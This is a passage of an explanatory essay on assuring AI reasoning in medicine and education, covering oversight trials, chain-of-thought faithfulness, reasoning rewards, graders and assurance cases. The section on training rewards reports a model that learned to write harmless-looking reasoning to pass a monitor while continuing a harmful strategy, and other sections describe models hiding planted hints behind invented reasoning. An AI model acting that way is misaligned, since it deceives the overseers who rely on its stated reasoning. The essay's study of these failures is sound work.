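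Whether this kind of reasoning is worth showing depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with showing the verdict alone, adding the reasoning raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by 6.6 points and cut rejection of correct ones by 3.4. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the net benefit is 0.8 × 3.4 − 0.2 × 6.6 = 1.4 points. Assuming people behaved the same way at other accuracy levels, the two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about two-thirds of the time, and below that the reasoning would do harm.

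Expertise mostly moved people in the opposite direction. Averaged over the five formats, tutors made fewer wrong acceptances than non-tutors (66% against 74%) but more wrong rejections (20% against 13%), and were less accurate overall (71% against 75%). The answers counted as right were the judgements of two other experienced tutors and a learning scientist, who settled their disagreements, so some of the tutors' "wrong" rejections may have been defensible.

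### Who gives the first opinion?

People could also commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered alone, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The AI could produce a table that compared both sets of diagnoses and gave evidence for and against each.

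Physicians scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both averages were higher than the 75% the second group scored before seeing the AI's advice. The AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group, a statistically significant difference.

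The trial didn't count wrong acceptances and rejections, but the before-and-after scores in the AI-second group give some idea of them. Physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The falls probably include wrong acceptances. Only 61 answers had full marks to begin with, so in at least 22 of the 83 unchanged cases the physician could have scored higher but didn't. Some of these may be wrong rejections, though in others the AI may not have offered a better answer.

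Letting the physician go first also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently, but only 3% when it had not. When the AI agrees with a physician, it may therefore be repeating the physician's own opinion. An obvious remedy is to give the AI only the case at first and bring in the physician's answer afterwards.

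Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer did not protect people from a malfunctioning AI. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with a simulated AI labelling each one. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third and 0% of the last. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the label.

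In the last ten recordings every label was wrong, so the accuracy rate is also the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice. It was 52% for those who had answered first and 65% for those who had seen the AI's label first. The participants who answered first had not become any worse at classifying the sounds alone, so many of them must have given up right answers. (The researchers also deliberately mismatched sound and picture in these recordings, which may have added to the confusion.)

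Participants also wrongly rejected some of the AI's correct labels. On the first ten recordings they were right 81% of the time, while copying the AI would have made them right 90% of the time, so they must have overruled more correct labels than incorrect ones.

Evidence from education is more indirect. Chen's *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* describes a mathematics course in which 148 undergraduates could use a chatbot or a tool that commented on proofs they had already written. Students who used the chatbot more tended to score lower on exams, even after adjustment for earlier performance, but use of the proof tool was not associated with lower scores. Struggling students may have used the chatbot more, and the study did not measure whether students accepted wrong advice from either tool.

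### When the confidence signal is wrong

The traffic light and a chatbot that hedges only when its confidence is low both rely on a confidence signal from the model, so they can misdirect trust if that signal is poor. General warnings, shorter answers and changes in the order of opinions don't need such a signal.

Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and the light turns red for 8 of those and for 9 of the 90 right ones. A physician who rejects every recommendation marked red avoids accepting 8 wrong ones but rejects 9 right ones. A physician who instead rechecks the chart when the light is red can do better, if the chart contains the answer.

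Now suppose the light turns red for only 4 of the 10 wrong recommendations. The other six appear in orange or green, and physicians may check them less carefully than they would without the light. Chanda and colleagues found a similar problem with citations that seemed to support a wrong answer.

The trial may have been an easy test of the traffic light. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models that rated the recommendations were judging errors that none of them had made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own errors, and the other two models might make some of the same ones.

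A statement of overall accuracy can mislead too. Schlicker's participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on only half of the 40 recordings. Their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did, and only 12.5% reported without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. This is a guess, because the study had no group that went without the figure. Even so, a hospital that displays a benchmark score would need to check that the score still holds for its own patients.

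## Is it enough to test outcomes, or must the reasoning be assured too?

Training, warnings and confidence signals only partly protect people from a model's bad reasoning. A hospital or school could therefore check the reasoning before letting anyone rely on it. It could instead measure whether its patients or students do better with the model, and keep the model if they do.

### The case for assuring the reasoning

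The argument for checking the reasoning has three premises:

1. Users act on the reasons that a model gives.
2. A model's accuracy does not certify its reasons.
3. Unsound reasons cause harm that an accuracy score misses.

Experiments support the claim that users act on an AI's reasons, though some users do so more than others. Tutors and lay people were more likely to accept an AI's verdict when it came with written reasoning, whether or not the verdict was right. Radiologists responded mostly to the diagnosis itself, and errors in the explanation influenced them less.

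There is stronger evidence that accurate answers don't guarantee sound reasons, as several teams have found false reasons behind right answers, in medicine and elsewhere. Models can also name the right diagnosis after handling an earlier step badly. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but did worse at listing the possible ones. The researchers tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases, and medical students scored each stage against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. A list of possible diagnoses isn't an explanation, but a doctor can use it similarly, to see what the model considered.

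The claim about harm has the least support. Wrong explanations left people in the building experiment with a poorer understanding of the styles, but it is still an inference that such false beliefs harm patients.

*Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) argues that evaluators should examine medical models' reasoning as well as their accuracy, and notes that few studies do. Sim and Chen expect transparency to increase clinicians' trust, which would lead to wider use and better results for patients. The link from trust to better results is doubtful, because explanations have sometimes made people trust wrong advice as well as right advice.

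Even if all three premises are true, they show only that an accuracy score is not enough. A trial of outcomes differs from an accuracy score because it follows the people who used the model.

### The case for testing outcomes

A trial that compares patients treated with and without a model's help measures harm whatever its cause. If trainees learn a false rule from the model and misdiagnose later patients, the results will include that harm, provided the trial lasts long enough to include those patients. Schools can measure outcomes more easily because they already test students. Li's team compared learners' scores and found that an error-prone statistics chatbot did harm, a finding that did not depend on analysing the chatbot's explanations.

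Medicine already relies on results more than on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still do not know for certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers had good theoretical reasons to give beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because those taking the supplements were more likely to develop the disease and to die.

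If hospitals give up a more accurate system for one that is easier to explain, patients may die. Some authors have therefore called prioritising interpretability a possible "lethal prejudice", a charge that *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out to answer. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that the explanation methods of the time were unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. It recommends rigorous internal and external validation of a system's results and cautions against requiring explanations.

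The comparison with drugs is a good argument against requiring faithfulness. A doctor can prescribe a drug that works, such as lithium, without knowing how it works, and by the same logic a hospital can use a model without knowing how it reaches its answers. The comparison is a weaker argument against requiring soundness, because people can learn from a model's explanation, as they can from the leaflet that comes with a drug. If the leaflet gave a false reason for avoiding some food, that reason should be removed even if the drug had done well in trials.

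One reply to the outcomes argument is that an accurate system helps only if people act on its output. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a system that monitored emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest, without giving a reason. On recorded calls, it detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those without them.

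Hildt thinks the missing explanations could have been one cause, because the dispatchers could not tell whether an alert was right. Poor training and the system's many false alarms could also explain the result, and no study has investigated which it was. The case supports both sides. The system was accurate on recordings but did not improve results in real use, and a trial revealed this without anyone examining the system's reasoning.

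*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, another reply published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can give users a better working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Trials can test the claim about accuracy because it concerns outcomes, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

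Outcome trials also have limits. Developers replace models so often that the version a hospital buys may not be the one that researchers tested. Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If a model's false rule harms one patient in 1,000, a trial in which 300 patients are exposed to it will probably see no case at all:

Chance of no case = 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

If a model followed a false rule that harmed one patient in 1,000, an outcome test would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case, and more to distinguish that harm from the harm that happens anyway. A specialist who read the rule in the model's reasoning might recognise at once that it was false.

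### When the model is better than its reviewer

Reviewing a model's reasoning could make results worse if the model is better at the task than the reviewer. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which the company described in *Science* in October 2026, is a possible example. It runs several AI agents as a panel that proposes diagnoses, debates them and settles on one. The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, explains that most evaluations give the model a fixed case description, whereas doctors revise their ideas as evidence comes in.

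Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose one of these physicians reviews the system's reasoning on 100 of the hard cases. The physician objects to the reasoning behind 10% of the right diagnoses and 30% of the wrong ones, and replaces each of those diagnoses with their own, which is right 36% of the time. The number of right diagnoses becomes:

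83 − 8.3 + 0.36 × (8.3 + 5.1) ≈ 79.5

So the review results in about three and a half fewer correct diagnoses. To make up for that loss while still rejecting 10% of the correct diagnoses, the physician would have to reject about 87% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, apart from Microsoft's two accuracy figures, but the radiologists who used GPT-4's advice also did worse than GPT-4 alone.

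This is a strong argument against letting a weaker diagnostician overrule the model whenever its reasoning looks wrong, but a much weaker one against reviewing the reasoning at all. A physician who finds a false reason can order another test or call a specialist instead of replacing the model's diagnosis with a guess. A hospital could also have experts read a sample of the model's reasoning before adopting it, which would not affect any patient's diagnosis.

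The comparison may also exaggerate how far the model would outperform a hospital's reviewers. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026) cites the objection that the physicians were generalists, while specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the study measured diagnoses in a simulation, so it did not establish that patients would do better. Anyone who insists on outcomes should want more evidence than this, and Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

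Another study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until prospective trials have tested them. Blackman reviews the arguments for and against requiring explanations and finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

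### What *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues

Barez and colleagues make the best-known case that a model's chain of thought is not enough to explain its answer unless someone has verified the reasoning by other means. They base this on other researchers' experiments, and they group the failures found in those experiments into three kinds.

| Failure | Example | What the text is still good for |
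|---|---|---|
| Reasons made to fit a bias | Given the hint "the answer is 4", a model invents arithmetic that leads to 4 | Very little, because it describes a process that didn't produce the answer |
| Error corrected without comment | A triangle's third side is 16 in one step and 13 in the next | The answer is right, but the written route to it may be wrong |
| Hidden shortcut | A model uses memorised patterns but describes a textbook method | Useful if someone validates it |

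In the first example, researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that it had worked backwards from the hint. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 because it needed that value to reach the hinted answer, 4. A reader can find the second kind of failure by checking the steps, but finding a hidden shortcut like this one requires looking inside the model.

Barez and colleagues say an explanation that hides a shortcut is incomplete, not false. That seems generous for 36 + 59, where the model described a method it hadn't used.

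They also suggest why such failures might persist. A language model does many computations in parallel, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, so it can describe only part of the computation. The model may also have several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues treat a step as irrelevant if changing it doesn't change the answer, and this test has the same weakness as removing one clinical finding at a time.

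The evidence shows that unfaithful reasoning happens, but it shows less clearly how often. Barez and colleagues cite, for example, findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, but both models are old. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

The paper's recommendations are more moderate than its title. It recommends that researchers, developers and practitioners not treat a chain of thought as sufficient evidence of how a model works. It also recommends that they test its faithfulness with rigorous methods, and report the results whenever they claim that the text explains the model. Under these recommendations, they can still use the chain of thought to communicate with users and to monitor models. The paper doesn't specify which tests to run or what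 result would be good enough, so a hospital could not use it to decide whether a model passes.

The main reply is that an imperfect chain of thought can still be useful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues answer that it may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. The textbook reasons support this diagnosis, but they are not evidence that the model will diagnose the next patient correctly if that patient only superficially resembles the cases it copied.

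Another reply is that on hard problems, the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, so they are part of the computation. Barez and colleagues concede that this can happen, and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task. This reply doesn't help much with questions a model can answer without written steps, which seem to include many medical exam questions.

People also rationalise, and nobody demands faithful accounts of a doctor's thoughts. Barez and colleagues respond that we can cross-examine people in critical jobs and check what they say against documents and licences, while readers often accept a chain of thought without such checks. They add that researchers may inspect the inside of a model but not of a person's head. Their claim that people don't normally learn to separate their stated reasons from their real ones is less convincing, because students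 learn to show the working that examiners want and doctors learn to write notes that will stand up in an inquiry.

### Which property does each use need?

Critics and defenders of chain of thought are often arguing about different properties. Critics mostly show that it can be unfaithful, while defenders mostly point to uses that don't depend on faithfulness.

A tutor's explanation must be sound. A student who gets a correct proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° loses nothing if the model memorised the fact and never used the proof. A clinician checking advice needs reasons they can verify against the chart, a guideline or the patient. An auditor who reads the reasoning to find hidden bias needs it to be faithful, because even a sound explanation is useless for that purpose if it leaves out the bias.

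This division works well for simple cases, but some uses don't fit it neatly. Suppose two pupils make the same two sign errors in algebra, and the tutor moves only one of them to easier exercises because that pupil had mentioned speaking another language at home. The tutor explains that sign errors are common and that practice will help, which is true. A check of the explanation would find nothing wrong, but the pupil now learns less algebra than they could have.

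The explanation of algebra in this case only needs to be sound, but an explanation of a decision about the pupil must also be faithful, as must explanations of marks, predicted grades and advice about which course to take. One tutor makes both kinds of claim in the same conversation, so it makes more sense to set the requirement for each claim than for the product as a whole.

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department an hour after her chest pain began. A model advises sending her home because her ECG and first troponin test are normal. The doctor finds both results in the chart. But the deciding factor for the model was an old note describing her as anxious, which its explanation doesn't mention.

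Verifying the stated facts would not protect this patient, but the doctor can also check whether those facts justify discharge. They don't, because troponin can take hours to rise after a heart attack, so one early result can't rule it out. If the stated reasons had been enough to justify discharge, what had caused the advice would hardly matter to this patient.

Clinicians therefore often do not need a model's stated reasons to be faithful, provided they check that the reasons are both true and sufficient to justify the decision. This fails when the stated facts do not settle the decision, for example when two patients need the last intensive care bed and there are good reasons for choosing either. An unstated factor can then determine the choice, and checking a single case will not reveal it.

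An auditor can test for such a factor without reading the reasoning, by deleting the word "anxious" or changing the patient's sex across many cases and recording whether the advice changes. But the auditor has to think of the factor first, and reading the reasoning can suggest what to test. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, similarly recommends using explanations to audit systems and catch their flaws and biases.

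Reasoning that shows a bias is much better evidence for an auditor than reasoning that shows none. If a model writes that the patient is probably just anxious, the auditor can investigate, but the absence of such a statement tells the auditor little, because medical models often leave out a suggestion that changed their diagnosis. Barez and colleagues report a similar argument that monitoring can work even if a model reveals only some of its bad intentions.

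### When training rewards good-looking reasons

If buyers start to demand good reasoning, developers will have a motive to train models to produce it. That training could improve the reasoning or only make it look better.

Suppose a model in training earns one point for a right diagnosis and up to one more for reasons that a grader approves:

Reward = right answer + grader's score for the reasons

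A model that recognises a diagnosis by its resemblance to earlier cases still gets the first point, for the diagnosis. It can earn the second, for the reasoning, either by working through the evidence or by attaching a standard justification for that diagnosis. If the grader can't distinguish the two, the training doesn't favour working through the evidence.

Some developers of medical models already include reasoning in the reward. Ren and colleagues describe schemes that score the coherence of the reasoning along with safety and diagnostic accuracy, and others that train on experts' preferences between outputs. AlphaMed's developers instead used simple rules to reward the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate, but medically meaningful reasoning still emerged. Leaving reasoning out of the reward removes one source of pressure to make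 it look good, but it also means that training doesn't directly reward sound reasoning.

There is evidence of this risk. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded a model partly on a monitor's verdict on its chain of thought. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the harmful strategy. Tanneru and colleagues tried to train models towards faithful reasoning by penalising inconsistencies, but on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons that had not caused their answers.

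Training affects more than appearances, though. In tests by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked that training. DeepSeek-R1 still left out the hint in 41% of cases.

The result probably depends on what the grader can check. A program can verify every line of an arithmetic solution, so a tutor trained with that program as its grader has to get the arithmetic right. The written steps may still not reflect how the tutor reached its answer, but a student mainly needs them to be sound. Few programs can verify a claim about why a patient's fever matters, so developers have to use people or other models as graders, and both miss many errors. A hospital should therefore give more weight to tests that the developer has never used in training, especially tests that change the case and record how the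 model responds.

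## What would an assurance case for a model's reasoning contain?

Suppose a hospital has tested a model on cases its developer never used in training. The hospital still has to explain why the results justify relying on the model's reasoning with its own patients. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that others can check it. According to the Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, a case study published by the UK government, industries such as health, energy and transport have used assurance cases for decades, mostly to argue that a system is physically safe. The law requires them in some settings.

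### How a case is built

An assurance case starts with a top claim about the whole system, for example that pupils can safely learn from an AI tutor's explanations. It divides this claim into testable sub-claims, each of which needs evidence. The case also states its assumptions, such as who will use the tutor and for which topics. *Pouring Your First Cup of TEA*, an introduction from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, calls these parts the goal claim, property claims, evidence and context. It adds an optional strategy, which explains how the argument is divided.

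The engineer Tim Kelly wrote in 1998 that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. A hospital that files only a benchmark score has unexplained evidence, because it gives no argument connecting the score to its patients.

A claim also has to be specific enough that it could be false. "The system is explainable" is too vague until the case's authors state who should be able to understand the system and whether users can contest its decisions. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests that authors also justify their choice of claims, which can help a reviewer notice a missing one.

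An assurance case can fail because an assumption is false, even if all its tests are accurate. Suppose the top claim is that doctors can safely act on an assistant's reasons because they check those reasons against the chart. If doctors don't check, the claim no longer follows, however well the assistant did in testing. Specialists in Tao's trial spent an average of 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report, so a hospital should measure how much its doctors check the assistant's reasons.

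The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York offer a free tool for drawing such cases, and it extends the method from physical safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. A companion catalogue lists techniques that could supply the evidence. One entry, the Institute's *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, describes how to assess whether a model's steps are logically valid, factually accurate and actually responsible for the answer. It suggests two kinds of perturbation test, which are altering the reasoning to see whether the answer changes and planting errors in the reasoning. It also suggests comparing the model's reasoning on equivalent problems.

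The entry's main example from education is a tutor that helps students balance chemical equations, where each step should conserve mass and charge. Checking for this tests soundness, and a program could do much of it by counting the atoms on each side. A case should include a separate sub-claim that the steps produced the answer, because the soundness test doesn't check that.

The entry also lists five limits. Reasoning that looks valid may still be a post-hoc explanation. A hard problem may have several valid solutions, so it is difficult to establish the right reasoning. Judging the steps takes expertise in the subject. Comparing many chains of thought takes a lot of computing, and doing so for every user would slow the system down. The entry sets no pass mark, so a school would have to choose its own.

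### Grading the steps

MedThink-Bench grades a model's reasoning against steps that experts wrote. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, collected 500 difficult medical questions, and physicians wrote out the steps needed to answer each one. A second model, the judge, reads the tested model's whole explanation and decides whether it supports each expert step:

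Reasoning score = expert steps supported / all expert steps

The preprint *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who develops a fever, a cough and a new shadow on his chest X-ray a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The three expert steps are that he has a bacterial infection, that he probably caught pneumonia in hospital, and that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like him. Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning included the first two steps but named a different bacterium. It scored 2/3, although the answer depended on the step it missed.

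The expert steps made the judge much more reliable. With them, its scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 to 0.27 when the judge had to identify the necessary steps itself. Without the expert steps, it also scored the models too high, giving each at least 0.82 when physicians' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

Even with the expert steps, physicians disagreed with about 15% of the steps that the judge credited. In one case, the judge credited a line of thought that the model later rejected. A judge like this can compare models, but it makes too many mistakes to show that a model's error rate is below 1%.

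The score also rewards what an explanation includes without directly penalising false additions. MedGemma-27B's claim that fibrosis isn't usually associated with clubbed fingers wouldn't lower its score if the expert steps for that question didn't mention fibrosis. MedGemma had the best reasoning score of the 12 models but answered only 38% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly with a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy is an inadequate measure of reasoning, but a hospital that chose among these models by reasoning score alone would have picked one that got most of the questions wrong.

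A case therefore also needs a check of every step that the model itself wrote. *MedPRMBench* (2026) is a benchmark for models that do this checking. A checking model marks each step as medically correct and logically sound, or as containing a clear error. It would catch the claim about fibrosis if it had the medical knowledge to identify the claim as false.

To build such checkers, developers need many steps already marked right or wrong. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes automated ways to mark them, including judging a step by whether the solution turns out right. That method would be a poor choice here, because it would tend to mark a false reason as correct when the answer is still right.

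Developers can also reward good reasoning steps during training. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to look up medical evidence and answer exam questions. They rewarded right answers and rewarded each step for meeting criteria designed with clinicians, such as whether the model had assessed the evidence it found and applied it to the patient. "Faithful" in the title means that the reasoning is grounded in that evidence, not that it reports what produced the answer.

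Across seven sets of questions, the models were on average 5.8 percentage points more accurate than models rewarded only for right answers. (The paper's introduction gives 10.8, which its results don't support.) Scoring the reasoning as a whole instead of step by step added half a point or less. The models' reasoning also scored about 15 points higher on the clinicians' criteria, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewarded those same criteria. Even after that training, the models scored under 20 out of 100 for reviewing their reasoning and final decision.

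*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, warns that step rewards are harder to collect than answer rewards and easier to game if developers specify them badly. This is another reason to test the finished model with checkers that were not used in its training.

### Flagging individual answers

Grading shows how good a model's reasoning is in general, but a doctor or teacher also needs to know which answers to distrust. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, a 2026 educational data mining study, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues tried to predict errors from the wording of models' explanations. Four models labelled what the teacher was doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons (for example, restating a pupil's idea or pressing for a reason) and explained each label. A simple program used the words in each of the 30,300 explanations to predict whether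 the label matched the one trained educators had chosen, and it was right 81% of the time.

It is less clear how many errors the program caught. The paper reports a recall of 85%, which is described in the abstract as the share of wrong labels caught and in a later section as the share of right labels kept. If the later section is correct, the other reported figures imply that the program caught about 76% of the wrong labels rather than 85%.

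The figures also imply that about half of the labels were wrong. A tutor is usually right, which makes its errors harder to pick out. If only one explanation in ten were wrong and the program worked equally well, then on either reading fewer than four in ten of its warnings would identify real errors.

Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer than explanations of right ones, and contained more hedges and fewer words such as "because". Word counts are still a crude guide. In one of the paper's examples, the words "might not be" in an incorrect explanation describe an idea from the lesson about measuring a floating object, but Ahtisham and colleagues treat them as a sign that the model doubted its label.

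The program did best on explanations from GPT-5 and o3 and worst on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It also did much worse on two kinds of teacher talk that require more interpretation. The researchers suspect that errors will become harder to detect as models write more fluently. The study covered labels for lesson transcripts, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a tutor's explanations to pupils.

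A flag can also be a probability. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) started with scores for how likely each of a model's answers was to be right. They adjusted the scores to match the share of answers that were right within each topic, then adjusted them again using yes/no questions about the chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step.

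Their results on computer security questions show why this helps. With topics alone, the score rated 87 answers as 70% to 80% likely to be right, and 75% of them were, so it looked accurate. But where the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 17 of 34 answers were right, compared with 48 of the other 53. Across four sets of general questions, taking the reasoning into account reduced the prediction error by 4.5% to 15.0%. (The error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0.)

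This method can work even when the reasoning is unfaithful, as long as some feature of the text keeps occurring with wrong answers. It needs the chain of thought, which some suppliers show only as a summary, and a set of answers already marked right or wrong that resemble the ones it will be used to check. Fedorova and colleagues tested it on the answers of one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B.

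A system that trusts a model's answer because the model repeats it when asked again will miss the mistakes that the model makes every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines a medical system that takes eight answers from a model and looks up more evidence until all eight agree. On MedQA, the eight answers agreed immediately for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of questions, 79.0% were wrong.

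Their method, ProbeGuard, checks whether the eight explanations behind a unanimous answer reach conclusions that support each other, then looks up evidence against the answer and asks the model again. Given this counter-evidence, the system changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones, so it still kept most of its wrong answers.

The researchers used both signals to decide when the system should withhold its answer, aiming to keep the error rate below 15% among the questions it answered. On MedQA, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered all of them. These answers covered about 32% of all the questions, and a clinician would have to handle the rest.

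Across all the questions, a related score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 69.6% of the time, where 50% is chance. Counting how many of the first eight answers agreed achieved 67.7%, so most of that performance didn't require the extra analysis. ProbeGuard's main contribution is on unanimous answers, where counting votes can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

ProbeGuard's error limit holds only if future questions resemble those used to set it, so a hospital would have to set the limit again when its mix of patients changes. The tests used multiple-choice questions and small models, and no clinicians took part.

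### Two worked cases

The two cases in this table are invented, including their thresholds. If a threshold applies to a difference between groups or runs, the difference must meet it even at the unfavourable end of its 95% confidence interval.

| | School mathematics tutor | Diagnostic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim** | Pupils aged 11 to 14 can safely learn to solve linear equations from the tutor's explanations | Emergency doctors can safely use the assistant's reasons to decide whether an adult with chest pain can go home |
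| **Assumptions** | The model stays the same, and a teacher sets the topic | The model stays the same, and doctors check its reasons against the chart |
| **Sub-claim on soundness** | Every step and rule it gives is true | Its stated facts are true and are enough to justify the advice |
| Test | Teachers read 300 explanations of questions that pupils really asked, and a program checks the algebra | Two specialists check its reasons in 300 recent cases from the hospital |
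| Threshold | No false step or rule | No false or insufficient reason |
| **Sub-claim on judgement** | It finds pupils' mistakes and accepts correct methods | Irrelevant details don't change its advice |
| Test | It marks 300 wrong and 300 right solutions from pupils' old work | It advises on 1,000 pairs of records that differ in one such detail, and on repeats of the same record |
| Threshold | It finds at least 90% of the mistakes and rejects no correct method | Its advice differs at most 2 percentage points more often within pairs than between repeats |
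| **Sub-claim on users** | Pupils can solve equations alone afterwards | Doctors catch its mistakes |
| Test | A randomised trial with 800 pupils, who take the final test without the tutor | A randomised trial on simulated cases, some with planted errors |
| Threshold | Pupils score at most 0.2 standard deviations below those taught as usual | When the advice is wrong, doctors are at most 5 percentage points less accurate than doctors without the assistant |
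| **Event that withdraws the tool** | Reviewers find false steps or rules in four of the 100 explanations they sample each month | A patient comes to serious harm after going home for a false or insufficient reason that the assistant gave |

The soundness tests apply to everything a pupil or doctor reads, because either might reuse a false reason later. The assistant's test also checks whether the reasons are sufficient, because true reasons can still be too weak to justify sending a patient home.

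Only the assistant's case tests for unstated influences. If the tutor also chose which pupils got easier exercises, its case would need the same test. The test includes repeats because a model's advice can change by chance. If the advice differs in 5% of pairs and 5% of repeats, the irrelevant detail appears to have no effect, and with 1,000 pairs the 95% interval extends about 2 percentage points either side of zero.

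The trials are the hardest part to run. With 400 pupils in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations on either side of the result, which is narrow enough for a threshold of 0.2. But few schools have 800 pupils of the right age, so a group of schools or the supplier would have to run the trial. The assistant may well fail on the sub-claim about users, because flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

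The withdrawal events differ because different people are expected to catch the errors. If an emergency department uses the assistant 100 times a week, a failure rate just under 1% would produce nearly one bad reason a week. This rate is acceptable under the assurance case because doctors are assumed to catch the bad reasons. If a patient is seriously harmed, this safeguard has failed, so the hospital withdraws the assistant while it investigates.

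Pupils can't be expected to catch a tutor's errors, so the school relies on sampling. If the tutor made errors in 1% of its explanations, reviewers would find four or more in a sample of 100 only about 2% of the time. If it made errors as often as GPT-4 did in Munich (7%), they would find that many about 93% of the time.

### What 300 clean tests show

The soundness thresholds allow no failures in 300 tests. That doesn't prove that the tool never fails, but it limits how often it is likely to. If a tool fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

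(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. For 300 tests, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A tool with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 300 tests.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
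| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

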